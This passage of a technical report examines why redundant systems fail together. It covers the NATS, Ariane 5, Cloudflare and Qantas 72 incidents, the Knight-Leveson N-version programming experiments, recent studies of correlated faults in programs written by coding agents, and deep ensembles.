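E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, but it can fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. If the same parcels are difficult for both methods, but B's designs fail on them five times as often as A's, a mixed pair fails together five times as often as two A designs, so diversity is a poor reason to choose a much weaker second method.

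The two methods also share any earlier steps, such as the specification. If the specification leaves out a kind of parcel, both teams may build machines that mishandle those parcels, and θ_A and θ_B are then both close to 1.

### The effective number of components

A single figure can give a rough idea of how much redundancy a set of components provides. Suppose M scales weigh the same parcel and the centre uses the average of their readings. Each scale's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two scales have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

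(σ²/M) × [1 + (M − 1)ρ].

With n independent scales it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number,

n = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ].

Ten scales with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, they are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4. However many scales the centre buys, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 at a correlation of 0.2 and about 1.43 at 0.7. At 0.7, ten scales therefore provide nearly all the benefit that any number could. The same limit applies to language models, so the measured correlations between them matter to anyone who combines their answers.

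The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe how software versions fail together. Two invented sets of programs show why. In both sets, each version fails with probability 0.005 and the failures of any two versions have a correlation of about 0.5, so three versions have an effective number of 1.5.

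In the first set, half of the versions fail on 1% of the inputs, as in the earlier example. In the second, all of them fail on 0.25% of the inputs, and their other failures are independent. A three-way vote fails with probability 0.005 in the first set and 0.0025 in the second. Voting therefore leaves the failure rate unchanged in the first set and halves it in the second, although the effective number is the same for both.

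### What redundancy costs

Three readers cost three times as much as one, plus the cost of the voter, and they have more parts that can break. If readers fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, a three-reader voting system that needs two working readers lasts on average only five sixths as long as a single reader. For the first 69% of a reader's average life, the system is more likely than a single reader to still be working, but after that it is less likely. Triple redundancy without repair therefore suits short missions better than long service.

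Protecting every step of a computation can require an enormous number of parts. Von Neumann's first construction roughly triples the number of parts for each step added to the longest chain, so a chain of ten steps would need about 59,000. He called the procedure impractical and turned to one that carries each signal on a bundle of wires. A more complex arrangement is also harder to understand and test, and its voters, switches and connections can have design faults of their own.

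People may also take less care when they know there is a backup. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made this argument about nuclear security in 2004. Suppose one inspector working alone misses 10% of damaged parcels. Two inspectors who are equally careful, and whose errors are independent, would together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30%, together they miss 9%, which is barely better than one inspector alone.

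Software developers have proposed saving effort in much the same way. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention arguments that each program in a voting system could be less reliable than a program that runs alone, and a suggestion that developers could buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Such savings depend on the programs failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson rejected after their experiment. If the cheaper programs share more faults, the vote won't make up for their lower quality.

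### What testing can't establish

Designers can do without this theory when they need only moderate reliability, by testing the complete system with its redundancy in place and counting its failures. Such testing can't confirm the failure rates that the most critical systems require. Littlewood and colleagues note that the usual target for catastrophic failures of flight-control software in airliners is one in a billion per flying hour.

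In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Ricky Butler and George Finelli, also at NASA, calculated how long such tests would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years. One failure is weak evidence, and waiting for three, which gives a reasonable chance of telling an acceptable system from one ten times worse, would take 342 years.

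Finding and removing faults one by one doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as its developers corrected it. They estimated that it would reach the target after about 17 faults had been removed. Finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases on average. Running them would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and the tests ran 1,000 times faster than that.

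Redundancy seems to offer a way round this only if the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, a rate testers can measure, and the system runs them once a second and votes on their outputs. If the failures are independent, the chance that the vote fails at least once in an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

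The testers would therefore have to show that the programs fail independently, but this takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, the vote would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, the system fails more than 300 times as often as predicted, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably record no joint failure. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence when joint failures are frequent, but no experiment of practical length can confirm it at these very low rates.

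Butler and Finelli's argument is about proving reliability before use, so it doesn't rule out highly reliable software. Littlewood and colleagues cite control and monitoring systems whose operating records indicate about four potentially safety-related failures in 100 million hours. They also find clear evidence that redundant software with diverse versions is more reliable than a single version, though experts disagree about how much more.

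Some safety systems also have reliability targets that testers can check. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the regulator accepted one in 1,000. About 3,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure would support the accepted figure with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 would support the original target.

These calculations require the test demands to occur as often as they would in real use. Littlewood and colleagues warn that testers can't use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

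## Identical backups that failed on the same input

A European rocket in 1996 and the UK's air traffic service in 2023 each relied on two computers running the same program, and in each case a mistake in the program stopped both computers. Redundant systems can also share a data file or the logic that combines their readings. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare sent one faulty file to machines across its network. On a Qantas airliner in 2008, the backup sensors worked properly, but the logic for combining the sensor readings let false ones through.

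### A flight plan with two places called DVL

An airline that wants to cross UK airspace files a flight plan listing some of the points on its route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, converts the plan to another format, adds more points and sends it to NATS, the company that controls most aircraft over the UK. A NATS system called FPRSA-R then extracts the UK part of the route for the controllers. FPRSA-R has a primary computer and a backup which, according to NATS (2023), has separate hardware, power and data feeds.

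On 28 August 2023, FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on the route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, had the same short code, DVL, although they are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The airline's plan listed only Devil's Lake, and Eurocontrol had added Deauville.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates UK aviation, asked an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the software's search:

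1. The software looked in Eurocontrol's longer list for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, and found APSOV.
2. It looked in the same list for the exit point and found SITET. The airline's plan didn't contain SITET, so the software rejected it.
3. It tried ETRAT, the next candidate, which was also missing from the airline's plan.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville. The airline's plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it, but that DVL was Devil's Lake.

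The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace in North Dakota, long before entering it. International standards require points with the same code to be far apart to avoid confusion, but this search checked only the code, not the location. The software couldn't extract a route from the result, so the primary computer raised an error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same search and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

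Engineers then tried restarting FPRSA-R. Restarting is also a kind of redundancy, because a second attempt often works when a fault is temporary. But the system that forwards messages to FPRSA-R kept each plan in its queue until FPRSA-R had finished processing it, so FPRSA-R received the same plan each time it reconnected and stopped again.

### Fifteen million plans without a double failure

FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without losing both computers. In its final report, NATS lists six conditions that a plan had to meet to cause the failure. For example, the two points with the same code had to lie on opposite sides of the UK, and the airline's plan had to omit the true exit point. If any condition had been absent, the software would have processed the plan normally. The same flight had operated before, but its exact track varies from day to day.

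This record is weaker evidence than it seems. If double failures occur at random at a constant rate, nearly five years without a double failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less often than about once every 20 months on average.

The record also covers two different versions of the software. In July 2024 the CAA panel added an appendix reporting that the 2018 version would have detected that the result was nonsense, passed the plan to staff and continued processing the others. NATS hadn't known about this check. The check disappeared in 2021, when the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, rewrote much of the program to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace. The plans that the older version handled are therefore poor evidence about the version that failed.

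Both versions also lacked a safeguard described in the guide to processing routes that NATS had given the supplier. This step would have made the software disregard a matching code that came before the entry to UK airspace, but the supplier's programmers missed it. NATS and the supplier tested the system on large numbers of past and simulated flight plans, but none had the combination that exposed the omission.

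### What the other protections achieved

NATS had two protections that didn't depend on FPRSA-R restarting. Its main flight data system stored plans for the next four hours, and staff could enter others by hand. The failure came at 08:32, so the stored plans would last until 12:32, but they became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height and route. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, while FPRSA-R typically processed 700 to 800 in a busy hour, so NATS had to restrict traffic well before the stored plans ran out. It limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and cut this to 30 by 13:00.

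The engineer with the skills to do a full restart was on call at home and reached the control centre at 11:47. NATS didn't contact the supplier until 12:39. The supplier understood the connection between the two systems better than NATS's engineers did, and estimates that it found a solution within half an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost two hours after the stored plans had run out.

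NATS estimated that airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. According to the CAA review, the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

NATS calculated that adding about 200 staff to the manual backup could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity in the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff had prevented the entire loss, they would have paid for themselves only if a failure this bad happened at least every seven to nine years. NATS also expected them to make more errors. The panel accepted that such an expansion wasn't justified.

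The panel disagreed with NATS about whether the software should have set the faulty plan aside. NATS argued that the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were at fault. The supplier added that later messages can amend earlier ones, so losing one might corrupt those that follow. The panel still concluded that the design should have isolated a plan that would stop the system. The 2018 version strengthens the panel's case, because it could have removed this plan from automatic processing without stopping.

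The panel also questioned why both computers ran the same software. NATS uses different programs in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said that developing, integrating and checking a second flight-plan program would cost too much. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of another air traffic service that used two. A cheaper precaution would have been to keep the backup from receiving the plan that had just stopped the primary. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have done this.

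### Ariane 4 software on a faster rocket

Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996 and broke up after about 40 seconds. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main computer while the other ran in parallel, ready to take over.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the inquiry that Lions chaired. The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the measuring platform and gave meaningful results only before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, engineers could restart it without repeating the alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but its developers kept the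 software the same as on Ariane 4.

The alignment program calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert, and the program raised an error.

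The developers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error, but they protected only four because protection uses processor capacity and they aimed to use no more than 80% of it. They left horizontal bias and two other variables unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The engineers were right about horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But Lions and the rest of the inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

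The backup unit failed first, 36.7 seconds after the ignition sequence began, because its specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. *Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency press summary, calls the failures simultaneous.

The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which used it as if it were flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a change of direction that hadn't happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

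Lions attributes the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of protecting only against random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because when one unit breaks down its twin is probably still working. But here it shut down two units whose hardware was sound. The error arose in a function that served no purpose in flight, and the inquiry suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

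Engineers had simulated many complete flights, but with software models in place of the real units, partly because they considered the units fully tested already. According to Lions, a ground test that fed a unit simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the fault.

### One faulty file across a network

Cloudflare handles traffic between websites and their visitors and protects the sites from attacks. It spreads this work across many machines in many places, so losing one machine should hardly matter. On 18 November 2025, however, visitors to many of its customers' sites began seeing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file that its bot-management system uses.

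This system includes a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or an automated program. A "feature file" lists the characteristics the model uses. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes to keep up with changes in bots' behaviour, and sends it to the whole network. When engineers changed the permissions on a database, a query began returning duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file.

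To run faster, the program that read the file reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. The enlarged file exceeded that limit. An error message quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) shows that the program treated loading the file as a step that couldn't fail. The program stopped when loading failed.

At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good files alternated with bad ones. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and substituted an earlier good one. Most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the failure began.

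Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic-handling program at the time. The newer one returned error pages, while the older one kept passing traffic but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots could turn away real people. Having two versions kept some sites available, but neither could calculate correct scores from a bad file.

### Good sensors and a flawed choice between them

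On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with three units that each measured its speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked correctly.

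The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report explains how spikes from one unit could affect the controls. The flight computers compared each unit's angle reading with the median of all three, but normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either unit's reading differed too much from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They excluded a unit for the rest of the flight only if its reading stayed wrong for more than a second.

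The computers did not exclude unit 1 because its spikes were too short. After 1.2 seconds they went back to using current readings, and if another spike arrived at that moment, it entered the average. If the true angle is 2 degrees and the spike is 50, the average is 26, so the computers push the nose down although the aircraft is flying normally. The median of the three readings would still be 2 degrees.

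The aircraft pitched down suddenly and threw people against the ceiling, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The bureau considered the logic generally very effective, and knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had caused such a dive. Unlike in the other three failures, where all the redundant components failed or received the same bad data, two good units were available throughout. The logic that chose between the readings was a single point of weakness, like von Neumann's unreliable voter.

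### Correcting the fault or containing the next one

| Failure | What the redundant parts shared | Changes made or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| UK air traffic control | Program code | A filter for similar flight plans, then a corrected search |
| Ariane 5 | Code and an assumption about horizontal speed | Stop alignment at lift-off, keep sending data after errors, test with the real trajectory |
| Cloudflare | A configuration file | Stricter checks on internally generated files, more switches for disabling a feature everywhere |
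| Qantas flight 72 | Logic for choosing between readings | New selection logic, better error detection in the units |

Some of these changes deal only with a fault that engineers had already found. NATS's filter and corrected search prevent another failure from duplicate codes, but a different fault in the program could still stop both computers. The CAA therefore planned to work with NATS on keeping the system running after unforeseen errors. Similarly, turning off Ariane 5's alignment program at lift-off removes one source of errors, while the recommendation to keep sending data also applies to errors from other sources. However, data sent after an error may be wrong if it comes from the faulty calculation.

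A second program from another team might have helped NATS, since its guide contained the step the supplier missed. It would have protected Ariane 5 less dependably, because both teams would have worked from a specification that left out the new trajectory, and could both have assumed that horizontal speed would stay low. At Cloudflare, a second program would have helped only if it handled a bad file better or used a separate source of data.

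Stopping was a safe choice for NATS, at least in the short term. Controllers already had flight plans for the next few hours, aircraft on the ground could wait, and neither NATS nor the panel found any safety incident caused by the failure. Setting aside the one faulty flight plan would have been better, as long as staff dealt with it before the aircraft arrived.

Stopping the inertial units destroyed Ariane 5, because a unit that shuts down in flight can't recover the rocket's orientation. The Qantas flight computers couldn't stop either, but they could have ignored the faulty unit and used the other two. Cloudflare's safest response depended on the website. A news site could probably have admitted visitors without a bot score for a few hours, while a shop facing automated fraud might have preferred to close.

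## Independently written programs that share mistakes

The backups at NATS and on Ariane 5 failed because they ran the same program as the primary. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming to avoid this. N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All N versions then process the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer.

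The method works only if the versions seldom fail on the same input. Avizienis called this the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach. He argued that teams working independently would be unlikely to leave faults that cause similar errors in two or more versions, but he didn't estimate how unlikely. Other engineers assumed that the versions would fail independently, which would make a wrong majority very rare.

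Some developers also hoped to reduce the work of testing by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. This method can't reveal a mistake that both programs make. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. Both systems responded safely when their programs disagreed. The Airbus system disconnected, and the signals turned red.

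### 27 programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson designed the first experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to decide whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. It produces 241 true-or-false values, including intermediate results.

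The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a failure if any of the 241 values was wrong or the program crashed. They estimated that a real system might take about 20 years to encounter a million unusual events of this kind.

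Individually the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and even the worst succeeded on 99%. But 1,255 inputs defeated two or more programs at once:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To find how many to expect by chance, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

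P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) and P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

If the programs failed independently, two or more would fail on the same input with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. With the observed failure rates, this gives about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

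Programs written by students at different universities failed on the same inputs, so attending the same university does not fully explain the common failures. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a single Irvine program failed on every one of those inputs.

### A missing case in the geometry

Several of the launch conditions depend on whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points between the lines to the other two. If the three points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when the chosen point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer checked for 0 degrees but forgot 180.

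This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of their calculations differed. Whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Knight and Leveson blame the programmers' poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification. An earlier experiment had already helped to remove ambiguities from the specification.

About half of the 45 faults found involved two or more programs. Either programmers make many similar mistakes, or debugging removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

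Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures, because some special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. This is expected under Eckhardt and Lee's model, which requires only that some inputs be harder than others.

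### The dispute with UCLA

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of their method. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis wrote that the results measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers" instead of the disciplined process developed at UCLA. Joseph added that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance test, and that the finished programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs. They could give a comparable failure rate for only one UCLA experiment, which was 27%, though they acknowledged that its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They also pointed out that nobody had shown that a different development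 process reduces correlated failures.

The critics cited a later UCLA study in which six teams used six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and a voter compares only their outputs. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence.

Joseph also objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs agree on it. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no majority has still failed. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values and got the same results, which suggests that programs that failed together were usually wrong about the same values.

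The critics raised scale as an issue, contrasting the six-page specification with UCLA's 64-page one. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. Both programs were very small by industrial standards.

The experiment still covered only one small problem and used students as programmers, as Knight and Leveson had acknowledged from the start. They concluded only that these programs didn't fail independently, and advised against assuming independence where lives are at stake. Kelly and other researchers reached the same conclusion in a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities.

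### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that programs whose failures are correlated can still be worth having, because a vote among three programs of ordinary quality may be more reliable than one program that receives all the effort. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined this argument using Knight and Leveson's data. A program chosen at random failed on about 698 inputs per million, while a vote among three chosen at random failed on 37, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640.

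Hatton also argued that the benefit of voting grows as programs improve. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one at a time:

| Programs removed | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Worst one | 354 | 32 | 11 times |
| Worst four | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
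| Worst 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |

Removing the worst program nearly halves the programs' average failure rate but hardly changes how often the vote fails. Much of the original 19-fold gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program. The gain becomes much larger when only the best programs remain, as Hatton predicted, but this estimate is based on very few failures.

NASA's data suggest that voting helps less when the individual programs are more reliable. In the operating conditions where single programs were most reliable, voting only halved the failures. In one of the conditions where they were much less reliable, it cut failures by a factor of 64. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the failures of better programs can be either more or less correlated, and that nobody can tell in advance which.

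The data also can't show what one team would achieve with three times the effort, because no team had that much. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha considered in 2001 how to use a limited development time, and almost always preferred one reliable program to three voting ones.

The evidence most favourable to redundancy comes from Hong Kong. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk had 34 student teams write the program from NASA's experiment, which estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 final tests. In those tests, 57 inputs caused two programs to fail, and none caused three to fail. If the four programs that failed some tests had done so independently, their failure rates would have produced about 63 inputs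 on which two failed, so shared failures were no more common overall than chance would predict.

All 57 joint failures involved one badly written program, whose team had inserted results for particular test cases by hand. It failed together with one other program 25 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. Because only four programs failed, the study provides little evidence about how often correlation occurs.

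Cai and colleagues estimate that voting among three programs improved reliability by 900 to 20,000 times. One of their calculations gives about 15,000 times, but it counts each joint failure in only one set of three. Two programs that fail together will outvote whichever of the other 32 joins them, so each joint failure affects 32 sets. Correcting for this reduces the improvement to about 456 times, which is still very large.

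The Hong Kong teams worked from a later specification than the NASA teams did, with most of the errors removed. Even so, they repeated some of the NASA teams' mistakes 17 years later and in another programming language. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams, for example, forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits, though testing caught this before the final trials.

### The same specification, written by coding agents

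A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write, run and correct programs. Agents have made extra versions cheap to produce, which removes one of the main objections to N-version programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models in five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Each model tried to write the launch program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no program, and nine produced programs that failed the checks, which included 200 acceptance cases. That left 48 programs.

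On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115.36 expected if they failed independently, a difference of 29.20 standard deviations. The difference was larger in 1986, but this doesn't show that the agents were more independent, because one program failed 10,469 times, which raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 coincident failures, against fewer than three expected if they failed independently.

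Programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or came from different suppliers. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, this happened in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages. It also happened in 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems, which mostly run models from different companies.

Most of these failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through them. The two circles are the same unless the triangle formed by the points has an angle of more than 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 encloses them, but the circle through all three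 has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the faulty program reports that the points don't fit. The mistake changes the answer only when the given radius falls between those of the two circles, which helps to explain how programs containing it passed 200 tests.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is reasonable for a smaller group of failures, where the specification was unclear about how to compare angles. It is less convincing for the failures involving circles, because the condition is clear and the agents chose the wrong geometry. Knight and Leveson's specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have learned from some of the same published solutions.

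### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful even though the programs' failures are correlated. They tried all 17,296 sets of three programs, using a vote to choose each set's output. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for sets of three, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. About 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

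Much of this gain comes from the one very bad program. A vote reliably removes such an outlier because no other program shares most of its failures. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each, and voting sets drawn from them would still average more than 120 failures.

Using three programs instead of one gave much less protection against the shared mistake. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A set of three fails on all 419 if it includes at least two of those 18 programs, as 31% of sets do. A single program chosen at random has a 38% chance of containing the mistake, so using three reduces the risk by less than a fifth. With five programs, the risk would still be about 27%.

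Most of the sets that never failed were also protected by flawless programs rather than by differences in their programs' mistakes. About 60% of all sets contain at least two of the 27 flawless programs, which outvote the third whatever it does. Only the remaining 9% of sets avoided failure because their faulty programs failed on different inputs.

More testing might have helped more than voting. At 419 failures per million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 98% chance of exposing the shared mistake in a program, compared with about 8% for 200 tests. But longer testing requires a trusted source of correct answers, and a developer may not have one, as Ron and colleagues did.

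### Other problems and other models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether such correlation extends beyond one specification. Twelve models, mostly small or older ones, wrote programs for 224 competition-style problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. They measured how much of the possible benefit each vote achieved:

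effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one program).

On average, 88% of single programs passed every test for their problem, compared with 90% when three programs voted and 91% when five did. Voting with three programs achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and voting with five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, those shares were 27% and 24%.

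Shared failures were also more pronounced on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary tests, pairs of programs shared an average of 2.04 standard deviations more failures than expected if they failed independently. On edge cases, the average was 3.39. Part of the increase arises because each problem had about 21 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests, and the same degree of overlap gives a higher score when there are more tests.

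Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed, and changing the programming language had only a small effect. The choice of models mattered more. On ordinary tests, the excess of shared failures was 0.80 standard deviations for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. A developer who wants programs with different mistakes therefore has to compare where the models fail, because differences in company or programming language are a poor guide.

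## Ensembles of neural networks on unfamiliar data

One team can make several versions of a neural network by training it repeatedly from different random starts. The copies have about the same accuracy but make some different mistakes, as D'Amour and colleagues found with 50 copies of ResNet-50. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of such copies. It usually does better than a single copy on damaged or shifted data, but the gain in accuracy tends to be much smaller than the accuracy both lose on such data.

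### Training the same network several times

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The members have the same design and the same training data, as Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain, and only the random elements of training differ. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a network design and a training set.
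2. Set every parameter to a random starting value, put the training examples in a random order and train the network as usual.
3. Repeat the second step with new random values until there are enough members, often three to five.
4. Run every member on each new input and average their outputs.

For a classifier, the outputs are probabilities. With M members, the ensemble gives answer y for input x the probability

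p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y|x).

Suppose three networks classify a photograph of a camel on grass as either "camel" or "cow", and their probabilities for "camel" are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.4. A majority vote would choose "cow" by two to one, but the average probability of "camel" is 0.58, so an ensemble that averages them predicts "camel". Averaging lets one confident member outweigh two uncertain ones, which helps only if confident members are usually right.

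### Error and disagreement

When the outputs are numbers, averaging helps by an exact amount, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby derived in 1995. Let y be the true value, fᵢ the output of member i and f̄ the average output. Each member's error is the sum of two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)².

Deviations from an average cancel out, so the middle term averages zero over the members. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

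(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus their average disagreement.

Suppose three networks estimate a parcel's weight from a photograph. The parcel weighs 10 kg and they estimate 9, 11 and 13 kg. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. The ensemble's estimate is the average of the three, 11 kg. Their squared differences from 11 are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 3.67 − 2.67, or 1.

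Now the networks estimate the weight of a 2 kg box of feathers as 9, 10 and 11 kg. Their average squared error is 64.67 and their average disagreement is only 0.67, so the ensemble's squared error is 64. Averaging removed only 1% of the squared error, compared with 73% on the first parcel, because all three networks overestimated the box's weight by a similar amount.

Disagreement can't be negative, so by this measure an ensemble is never worse than its average member, though it can be worse than its best one.

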